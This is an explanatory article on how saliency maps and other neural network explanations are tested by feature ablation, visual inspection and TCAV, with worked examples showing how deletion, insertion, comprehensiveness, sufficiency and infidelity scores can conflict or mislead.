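# Feature ablation, visual inspection and TCAV as tests of neural network explanations, and how each can mislead

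## What an explanation claims and how it can be checked

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixels and returns one number for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Its answer is the class with the highest number. The network computes these numbers using millions of learned weights, and nobody can read the reasons for an answer directly from those weights, so researchers have developed explanation methods. For images, these methods usually produce a saliency map, or attribution map, which gives every pixel a score representing its importance to one output and is drawn as a heatmap over the picture. People check these maps in three common ways, all of which can mislead. They remove the highlighted pixels and see how the output changes (feature ablation), look at the map and judge whether it makes sense (visual inspection), or measure how sensitive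 the network is to a concept such as "striped" (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV).

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bird", and the saliency map highlights the bird but not the branch or the sky. The map describes how the network used the photograph, so it is false if the "bird" score did not depend on the pixels in the way the map shows. For example, if nearly all the training photographs of birds had blue sky in them, the network might have learned to rely on the sky and would give the same label with the bird painted out. A reader could not detect this by looking at the photograph and the map.

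### Scores, gradients and the maps made from them

The number for each class comes in two forms. The logit, $S_c$, is the raw output for class $c$ and can take any value. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

"Class score" can mean a logit or a probability, and the choice can change whether a pixel appears to matter. Suppose a network with two classes sees a photograph of a cat and a dog, and gives a logit of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". If covering the dog lowers the dog logit to 1 and leaves the cat logit at 5, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The dog's pixels therefore counted against "cat" when the score is the probability, but had no effect when it is the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit when they generated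 images to maximise a class, because a probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall.

The gradient of a class score contains one derivative per pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear model, $S_c = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, though the approximation may fail further away. The gradient gives the weights of that linear function.

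The network's layers turn the pixels into logits. A layer's activation is the list of numbers the layer produces for a given input. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images when most of these methods appeared, the activations form a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map shows where in the image a learned pattern occurs.

Seven methods of making a map recur in the literature on checking them:

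- Plain gradients give each pixel the size of its derivative, which Simonyan and colleagues take as the largest absolute value across the colour channels.
- Gradient times Input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image (often black) to the actual picture and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
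- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the picture many times over, makes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps.
- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the calculation passes back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weights each feature map of a late layer by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the weighted maps up and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap.
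- Occlusion, from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covers one part of the picture after another with a grey square and records the classifier's output each time.

According to *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), the gradient methods usually start from the logit, whereas Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class.

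These methods measure different things, as a function of one variable shows. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is Gradient times Input. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 gives 1, since the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2. Occlusion, replacing $x$ with 0, also gives 1. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the zero a defect of gradients, because an input that changed the output should get some credit. But the zero correctly describes the effect of small changes to $x$, and the 1 correctly describes the effect of removing $x$. The mistake is to read one as the other. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which is a much stronger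 claim than a derivative can support.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people want in an explanation: faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other.

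A network trained to detect tumours in chest X-rays could learn to rely on a small marker in the corner of the scans if most of the positive training images came from one hospital that adds it. Suppose one explanation method produces a map centred on the lesion in the lung. A radiologist would find this map plausible, but it is unfaithful because erasing the lesion would not change the network's output. Another method produces a faithful map, centred on the marker, which the radiologist would take for a malfunction. Anyone who chooses between the methods by how their maps look will reject the map that reveals the network's fault.

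Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. They conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-made answer keys, such as outlines of the region that ought to matter. An answer key reflects how people think the task should be done, and a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes.

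Plausibility still has some value. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations in *Unifying VXAI*, and they regard studies with people as the gold standard for testing whether explanations help people. Whether an explanation helps people is a separate question from whether it is true.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same view and concludes that the result of a check is also a matter of degree.

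### Why there is usually no correct map to compare with

A map for an ordinary trained network can't be checked against the correct one, because nobody has it. Smilkov and colleagues faced this problem when they saw scattered bright pixels in plain gradient maps. They could not tell from the maps alone whether the pixels were an artefact of the method or whether the network really did depend on scattered pixels.

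Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of a bird and two different heatmaps for it. The model's logic may be sound or flawed, and the explanation may be faithful or unfaithful, which makes four combinations. They say that a person who judges the explanation by how plausible it looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

Human-drawn outlines don't reliably show whether an explanation is accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues considered scoring maps by the share of importance that falls inside a box around the object, but found a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also highlighted the leaf. If butterflies in the training data tend to sit on leaves, the network may well use the leaf as evidence, and an accurate map would lose points for showing it. They report that every empirical test they could think of left it unclear whether a problem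 came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method.

Even complete knowledge of the model may not yield a single correct map. For example, suppose the function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input throughout. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", even though the function is fully known. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two maps is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. The disagreements are large in practice. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna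 and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that any two of three published faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open, such as what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons are relevant to that claim.

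Researchers come closest to knowing the correct explanation when they plant a shortcut, a feature they tie to a label in training so that they know what the model relies on. This knowledge tends to be coarse. For example, they may know that a network depends on a caption but not which pixels of the caption matter.

### The question behind each check

Feature ablation tests whether the output changes when parts of the input are removed. If a heatmap marks a bird's head as most important, the test removes the head and measures how far the "bird" score falls. A deletion curve tracks the score as parts are removed one after another in order of their ranking. Jacovi and Goldberg regard heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter more than others, and ablation as a stress test of those claims. They also point out an underlying assumption, that the parts contribute independently. This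 assumption can fail in a photograph with two birds. Removing either bird may leave the score almost unchanged because the other is enough, so a map that correctly highlights both would appear to be wrong.

In visual inspection, a person judges whether the map makes sense, so the test measures plausibility. It needs no further computation, and it can raise a useful question, such as why a map repeatedly highlights the corner of an X-ray.

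TCAV tests whether a class is sensitive to a concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the user defines the concept with example pictures, such as pictures of striped things. A simple classifier then finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates these pictures from random ones. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction. The result is a single number for "striped" and "zebra" rather than a heatmap.

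TCAV is itself an explanation method, so it can be unfaithful like any other. Sarpong and Commey treat it as a line of research separate from feature attribution and complementary to it. Researchers can use it to check saliency maps in two ways.

TCAV can test a claim that somebody has read off a saliency map. Kim and colleagues describe two cat photographs whose maps differ in how brightly the ears show up. Each map covers a single picture, so the maps can't show how much ears matter to the class "cat", but a user can collect pictures of cat ears and compute a TCAV score for the whole class. Kim and colleagues ran this type of test on an earlier visual finding, which came from a synthesised image instead of a saliency map. Mordvintsev and colleagues had generated a picture that strongly activated a network's "dumbbell" neuron, and it showed an arm holding the dumbbell. Using 30 pictures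 per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried.

The other use of TCAV is as a second explanation of the same model, to compare with a saliency map. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then compared what TCAV and saliency maps each showed about the networks' reliance on the caption. Outside such an experiment, a disagreement between the two is hard to interpret, because the map of one zebra photograph may correctly highlight the grass while the class as a whole is sensitive to stripes. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because TCAV and most saliency methods use derivatives of the same class score. Where that score has levelled off, as $f$ does above $x = 1$, both can give misleading results.

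### Unfamiliar inputs and random controls

Removing part of an image means replacing it with something else, such as a grey square. The altered image may be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's response to it may be arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to ablation tests, because the score may drop either because the evidence is gone or only because the image is unlike the training data. They consider this less of a worry for linear models, where removing one feature can't cause strange interactions among the others.

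Whether an image is unfamiliar to a network depends on the images it was trained on. Simonyan and colleagues trained theirs partly on images with random parts zeroed out, so a blanked patch would probably have disturbed it less than it would a network trained only on whole photographs. TCAV can have the same problem as ablation, because users can supply concept pictures from anywhere, and close-ups of a texture may produce activations that no ordinary photograph would.

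A second precaution is the random control, which means putting a random ranking, map or concept through the same test to see what chance produces. Deleting a third of a picture will usually hurt the score whichever third goes, so a drop is evidence for the map only if it is bigger than the drop from deleting the same number of pixels at random. Kim and colleagues note that a randomly chosen set of images still yields a concept direction, and they discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from the level expected by chance. For visual inspection, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no access to the network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They also ran a randomisation test, comparing maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose weights they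 had made random.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* states that a check must be capable of refuting the explanation. A check that random rankings and random concepts pass as easily as the real ones does not meet this requirement. A random control also offers some protection against the out-of-distribution problem, since random deletions produce strange images too. The protection is only partial because random deletion usually leaves scattered holes, while a saliency map often picks out one solid patch, and a network may respond quite differently to the two kinds of damage.

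## Running an ablation test and reading its score

To run an ablation test, the tester first chooses one number to track. For an image classifier, this is normally the score of the class that the network predicts for the intact image. The tester tracks the same class throughout, even if another class scores higher after some pixels are removed. The score can be a logit or a probability, and the two can give different results, as they did for the cat and the dog.

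Next, the tester ranks the features by the importance the explanation gives them. Many ablation tests use only this order, so two saliency maps that rank the pixels identically get the same result, however different they look. The tester also has to decide where to rank features with negative scores. A pixel that counts against the class normally goes at the end, but a tester who ranks by absolute size may put it near the front, where removing it raises the class score early in the test.

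A feature can be larger than a single pixel. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of models that read scanned documents, grouping pixels into square patches and fragments of text into whole words. Some of the explanation methods it tested score every pixel and others score only whole regions, so a fair comparison needed common units.

The step size is how much the tester removes at a time. Removing the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one by one would take 50,176 runs of the network for a single map. Saifullah and colleagues removed 1% of the features per step, which takes about a hundred runs. Even so, their tests that follow a ranking took about 3 seconds per explanation on document classification, while tests that remove random groups of features took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Larger steps require fewer runs, but they blur the beginning of the curve, which shows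 the effect of removing the top-ranked features. The tester can also reduce the number of runs by measuring the curve only at random points. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) derives a bound on the resulting error. For a score between 0 and 1, the bound implies that 200 random points give an area under the curve within 0.1 of the true one at least 96% of the time.

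At each step the tester overwrites the next features in the ranking with a replacement value, runs the network and records the score. The choice of replacement value can change the result. The tester can also start with every feature replaced and restore them in order. The network's weights stay the same throughout, unlike in tests that retrain it on pictures with features removed. Plotting the scores against the share of features removed or restored gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the test as one number.

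That number means little until it is compared with the results for random rankings on the same test. Saifullah and colleagues therefore report one of their main scores as the difference between the results for the explanation's order and a random order. A single random order may do unusually well or badly by chance, so it is safer to average several. Even then, part of a drop may come from the damage to the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also raises this difficulty.

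### The formulas

Shanklin and colleagues restate the best-known versions of the test in a shared notation. Let $s(x)$ be the score for the input $x$, and let $S_k$ be the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest. For any set of features $S$, let $x_{-S}$ be the input with those features removed and $x_{S}$ the input with only those features kept.

Pixel flipping, in the version by Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), divides the picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrites them with random values, the most important square first. The result is the average drop in the score over $L$ steps, or the "area over the perturbation curve":

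$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x_{-S_k})\big]$$

A higher value is better, because it means the score fell early. Samek and colleagues average the result over many pictures.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves together with RISE, a method that makes saliency maps by covering random parts of a picture. For deletion, they set pixels to zero in order of importance, so a good ranking gives a small area. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the picture and restore the original pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. If $s_i$ is the score after step $i$ of $n$ equal steps, the area in both cases is

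$$\mathrm{Area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_{i-1}+s_i}{2}$$

For text, an explanation often takes the form of a rationale, a set of words $R$ offered as the reason for the output, without a separate score for each word. The top few words of a ranking can serve as a rationale too. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) defined two measures for rationales in their benchmark ERASER, both using the probability of the predicted class:

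$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x_{-R}) \qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x_{R})$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, so lower is better, despite its name. When the explanation ranks the words, DeYoung and colleagues compute each score with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as the rationale, then average the results.

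### A worked example

Suppose a model has three features, each present (1) or absent (0), and computes

$$s = 0.1 + 0.5\max(x_1,x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

The input is $(1,1,1)$, which scores 1.0, and removing a feature sets it to 0. Removing $x_1$ alone changes nothing, because $x_2$ keeps the maximum at 1. Removing $x_2$ alone changes nothing for the same reason. Removing both costs 0.5, and removing $x_3$ costs 0.4. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable, there are only three rankings to compare:

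| Ranking | Deletion curve | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.583 | 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.683 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.683 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.583 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.717 | 0.1, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.717 |

A random ranking has an average deletion area of 0.661. The ranking $x_1, x_2, x_3$ does worse because redundancy hides the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which together contribute more to the output than $x_3$ does. Anyone who saw only the areas would conclude that the explanation was worse than guessing. The curve is more informative, since it stays flat when $x_1$ is deleted and then drops by 0.5 when $x_2$ is deleted too. But a ranking that puts useless features first also produces a flat start, so a flat start doesn't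 prove redundancy.

Real inputs often contain redundant features, as in the photograph with two birds. A tester can find redundant pairs among three features by trying every combination, but 50,176 pixels have too many combinations to try. The test therefore tries only one sequence of combinations and misses any redundancy that shows up only in the others.

The third ranking in the table has the worst deletion area and the best insertion area. The first two features it adds, $x_3$ and one of the interchangeable pair, are enough to restore the full score. Deletion must remove both members of the pair to destroy the score, and this ranking leaves one of them until last.

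The conflict arises because Petsiuk and colleagues delete the most important features first. Møller and colleagues' formula for the deletion curve removes the least important features first. If both tests use the same replacement value, this deletion curve is the insertion curve reversed and turned upside down, so the two can't conflict. Anyone comparing deletion scores from different papers should check which order each paper used.

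Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations of the same model in opposite orders. Suppose one explanation names only $x_3$ and another names only $x_1$. The comprehensiveness of $\{x_3\}$ is 0.4 and that of $\{x_1\}$ is 0, so $\{x_3\}$ looks better. For sufficiency, lower is better. The sufficiency of $\{x_3\}$ is 0.5, since $x_3$ alone scores 0.5, and that of $\{x_1\}$ is 0.4, since $x_1$ alone scores 0.6, so $\{x_1\}$ looks better.

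Both results are correct. The claim "$x_1$ is the reason" is false if it means that the output would be lower without $x_1$, but true if it means that $x_1$ alone gets closer to the full output than $x_3$ alone does. Longer explanations can conflict in the same way. $\{x_1,x_2\}$ has the higher comprehensiveness (0.5 against 0.4), but $\{x_1,x_3\}$ has a perfect sufficiency of 0.

### How much the scores disagree in practice

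Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to such scores. Shanklin and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the scores do not all measure the same notion of fidelity. Møller and colleagues cite the paper as finding that the outcome depends on the replacement value, the number of steps and whether the most or least important features are replaced first.

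Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement than this suggests. They applied 13 explanation methods to four models on eight sets of documents and computed 17 measures, nine of them for faithfulness. They then compared how the measures ranked the methods. Five of the nine correlated strongly with one another, including the area over the perturbation curve and sufficiency. A sixth, which compares the sum of the removed features' importance scores with the change in the output, correlated moderately with the others, at roughly 0.5 to 0.65.

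Two measures, monotonicity and infidelity, correlated with none of the others. Monotonicity is 1 if the score changes steadily in one direction as the features change in order, and 0 otherwise. A little noise in the curve is enough to make it 0, and most explanations scored 0. Infidelity compares the changes an explanation predicts with the changes that occur. Saifullah and colleagues used a version that adds noise to the input, and it gave nearly the same value to every method except the two that derive importance from the model's attention weights. They judge both measures unsuitable for their setting.

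The other measures ranked the methods similarly over many documents, which is reassuring. But comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both rank one method higher on average and still conflict on a particular explanation, as they do in the three-feature example. The measures also used the same replacement values and feature grouping, which probably made their results more alike.

The explanation methods also used those replacement values and groupings. This affects how to interpret the main result, that Occlusion was the most faithful method overall. Occlusion covers parts of the input, and most of the faithfulness measures do much the same. Its high rank shows that it predicts the effects of removal well, but it is less clear whether it also describes what the model does with an intact document.

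### Why the scores disagree

Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflicts to three choices, which every score settles in its own way. The first choice is the comparison: which altered inputs to try. The second is the assessment, meaning what counts in the explanation's favour at each altered input. The last is the aggregation, or how to combine the assessments into one number. They write this as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

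where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses each one and $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates the results. They rewrite eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six are enough to show the pattern:

| Score | Comparison | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | A large drop | One comparison |
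| Pixel flipping | Top features removed, at several sizes | A large drop | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | A high remaining score | One comparison |
| Insertion area | Top features restored, at several sizes | A high score | Mean |
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Predicted change close to the actual change | Mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of a fixed size replaced | Importance of the group in step with the drop | Correlation |

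Comprehensiveness and pixel flipping score each altered input the same way and differ only in which altered inputs they test. Sufficiency differs from both in which features it keeps and what result counts as good.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result within a single score. For an explanation that gives the features the importance values $\phi$, infidelity is

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

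where $I$ is the change subtracted from the input. In the three-feature model, suppose the tester removes one feature at a time. The actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the explanation $(0, 0, 0.4)$ gets a perfect infidelity of 0. The explanation $(0.25, 0.25, 0.4)$, which divides the shared 0.5 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, gets about 0.04. Now suppose the tester removes all three features at once. The actual drop is 0.9, which the second explanation predicts exactly, while the first predicts only 0.4 and gets 0.25. Both tests compute infidelity correctly.

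Shanklin and colleagues prove that published scores can conflict, using a model with four features and three explanations of one output. The first explanation has the best infidelity score, the second the best sufficiency and the third the best comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the conflict doesn't depend on features that count against it.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why scores might disagree. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might be measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error, or they might share a general idea of faithfulness that is too incomplete to determine a score. Shanklin and colleagues think the last explanation fits best. All the scores they examined compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, but a saliency map or a rationale doesn't come with a statement of what it predicts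 about that behaviour. If they are right, there is no single correct score to find, and testers should choose a score that suits how the explanation will be used.

Their main case is lending in the United States, where a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the rejected applicant with an approved one. The method switches groups of features from one applicant's values to the other's in every possible order and averages each group's effect.

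Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so each gets 2, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

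This counts against the method if the notice is meant to help people find mistakes or improve their applications. But lenders shouldn't necessarily rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$, changing only one has no effect, so neither would appear on the notice. The framework from Shanklin and colleagues leaves open how lenders should rank factors, but it is useful because it makes the tester state the choice.

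The framework from Shanklin and colleagues doesn't cover every disagreement between scores. It is limited to tests that leave the model unchanged, and it separates the disagreements it describes from ordinary measurement faults. Monotonicity had such a fault in the document study, where small amounts of noise overwhelmed it. When two scores conflict, it helps to check that each distinguishes good explanations from random ones before asking whether they measure different things.

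### Higher scores without better explanations

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found an example in tests of decoder-only language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Deleting words outright leaves text unlike anything the model normally reads, so Zhao and Shan had proposed a softer test in 2024. Each word has an importance score between 0 and 1, and the tester keeps the word with that probability and otherwise blanks its internal representation. Let $\Delta(X')$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the full text and for the altered text $X'$, and let $\Delta(0)$ be the distance when every word is blank. The soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness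 are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \Delta(0)-\Delta(X'_{\text{keep}})\big)}{\Delta(0)} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta(X'_{\text{drop}})}{\Delta(0)}$$

For $X'_{\text{drop}}$ the probabilities are reversed, so that important words tend to disappear. Higher is better for both.

The flaw is that a method that gives high importance to everything keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan measured this on film reviews with the language model Llama. Random importance scores, used as a control, kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, the second-best of the eight methods compared, and Integrated Gradients got 0.089.

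Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every importance score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$. Squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 without changing their order. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

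With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency of nine methods on both Llama and Mistral, a second language model. The comprehensiveness results are less convincing, because random scores still had a higher average than three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. On one set of short film reviews, random scores beat every real method on one of the models. Huang and Chan observe that the real methods outperform random scores only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5. They can't say whether this is because the models need the surrounding words as context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

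Huang and Chan also introduce an explanation method, Grad-ELLM, which has the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, its lead depends on a single set of yes-or-no questions, where removing the important words often changed the output more than blanking the whole input. Without that set, plain attention weights would average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. Grad-ELLM ranks seventh of nine for sufficiency on both models. Huang and Chan acknowledge that they designed it to spread importance in a way that scores well on their soft test, and that it may do less well on ordinary deletion and insertion.

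Changing the model can also improve the scores. Hsia and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could greatly improve comprehensiveness and sufficiency on text benchmarks without altering the model's predictions or explanations for ordinary test inputs. In the three-feature model, for example, the explanation $\{x_1\}$ has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.4. Suppose someone adds a rule that makes the model output 0 whenever $x_1$ is missing and 1 whenever $x_1$ is the only feature present. The complete input still scores 1.0 and the explanation is still $\{x_1\}$, but its comprehensiveness is now 1 and its sufficiency 0, the best possible values. The explanation does describe the altered model more accurately, but only on inputs with features removed, which the model would receive only during testing.

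Møller and colleagues optimize the score directly with a method called Ra-NEM. They train a second network to draw saliency maps for a classifier whose weights stay fixed. For each training picture, they choose several values of $k$ at random, keep the map's $k$ highest-ranked pixels and fill the rest with zeros, blur or noise. The reward is the probability that the classifier still gives to its original class. Averaged over $k$, this reward is the area under an insertion curve. Selecting the top $k$ pixels is abrupt and gives no useful gradient, so they use a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

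Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on 1,000 photographs and four classifiers, scoring each map by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, and RISE had 0.422. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers, but on two of those its lead over the runner-up did not reach the significance level reported for the other comparisons. On the fourth, VGG16, it came fifth with 0.395, compared with 0.532 for RISE. They suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map from what it learned in training, whereas most of the other methods probe the classifier afresh for each picture.

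It seems reasonable to optimise these areas directly, since researchers already use them to choose between methods. Many earlier methods also look for a small set of pixels that preserves the output, and Ra-NEM extends this to sets of every size at once. Ra-NEM is also fast, taking 0.004 seconds per picture where RISE takes almost 13. Under one condition, the ranking with the largest insertion area has a clear meaning: its top $k$ features are the best possible set of $k$ features for every $k$.

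The condition is that the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below. Møller and colleagues concede that this is "arguably unrealistic" for many models. It fails, for example, if two features add 0.6 together but nothing separately, while a third adds 0.3 by itself. The third is the best single feature, but the other two are the best pair, so no ranking gives the best set at both sizes. They say the method is usable without the condition, and that anyone who draws a single map of relative importance assumes something similar.

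The test may now measure how well the second network learned its task, because Ra-NEM trains on pictures with pixels replaced by zeros, blur or noise, and the test also replaces pixels with zeros and blur. The evaluation pictures are new, so the network can't simply have memorised them. But a map could still score well by finding pixels that keep the classifier's output high in a damaged picture, even if the classifier didn't rely on them in the original.

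Møller and colleagues ran three further checks. In the first, Ra-NEM changed the predicted class by removing the smallest share of the picture (17% on one classifier, compared with 24% for RISE), but this is another deletion test. In the second, they added slight noise to the picture, and Ra-NEM's maps changed least. This shows stability, but a map that never changed would score even better. In the third, they randomised the classifier's weights, and Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely. This is evidence that the maps depend on the classifier, but not that they identify the right pixels.

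In one example from Møller and colleagues, a photograph of a hammer, Ra-NEM highlights the shaft and the outline of the head. They take this as a sign that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. That may be correct, but a classifier can use pixels it doesn't need. In the three-feature model, $x_1$ and $x_3$ together give the full score without $x_2$, but the output would depend on $x_2$ if $x_1$ were missing.

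## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

In the three-feature model, 0 meant that a feature was absent, but no pixel value in a photograph has that meaning. An image classifier needs a number for every colour channel of every pixel, so a tester can remove a pixel only by giving it another colour, and any colour can count as evidence. A black patch over a dog's head hides the head, but it also adds a dark shape with sharp edges, which may raise the score of another class.

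A black or grey patch can affect a network's prediction, even though people tend to read it as blank. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave a version of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, pictures made entirely of replacement values. If such a picture carried no information, every class would get about the same score. They tried eight kinds of replacement, and for most of them the network confidently predicted a class.

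Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, called the resulting distortion "missingness bias". They found that blacking out parts of a picture skewed the outputs towards unrelated classes and made the network worse at using the parts still visible. The bias also harms explanation methods that work by removal, such as LIME, which hides random groups of pixels and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Jain and colleagues found that it made LIME's maps inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

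*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures the bias as an overall shift in the model's predictions across many altered inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 1% of a set of photographs "television", but 10% after random patches are blacked out. The patches added no televisions, so the increase is a side effect of the replacement.

Hase, Xie and Bansal raised a related objection in 2021. As Picard and colleagues summarise it, a network's response to out-of-distribution inputs depends partly on the random weights it had before training. Two networks trained on the same data could agree on ordinary photographs but respond differently to a photograph with holes in it. An ablation score would then partly reflect these initial weights, which people don't expect an explanation to describe.

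### The usual replacement values

Testers can replace a removed feature in several ways, each with a weakness. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) discusses the drawbacks of using the mean, noise or blur.

- Black is simple, but it changes little where the picture is already dark and creates sharp-edged shapes elsewhere.
- The mean colour of the dataset is less extreme. A pixel that was already close to the mean hardly changes, though, so its information may survive.
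- Noise gives each pixel a random value. It breaks up patterns across a large region, but it adds fine detail that ordinary photographs don't have.
- Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. This adds no sharp detail, but it may leave much of the information in place.
- Inpainting uses a separate generative model to fill the hole with content that fits the surroundings.
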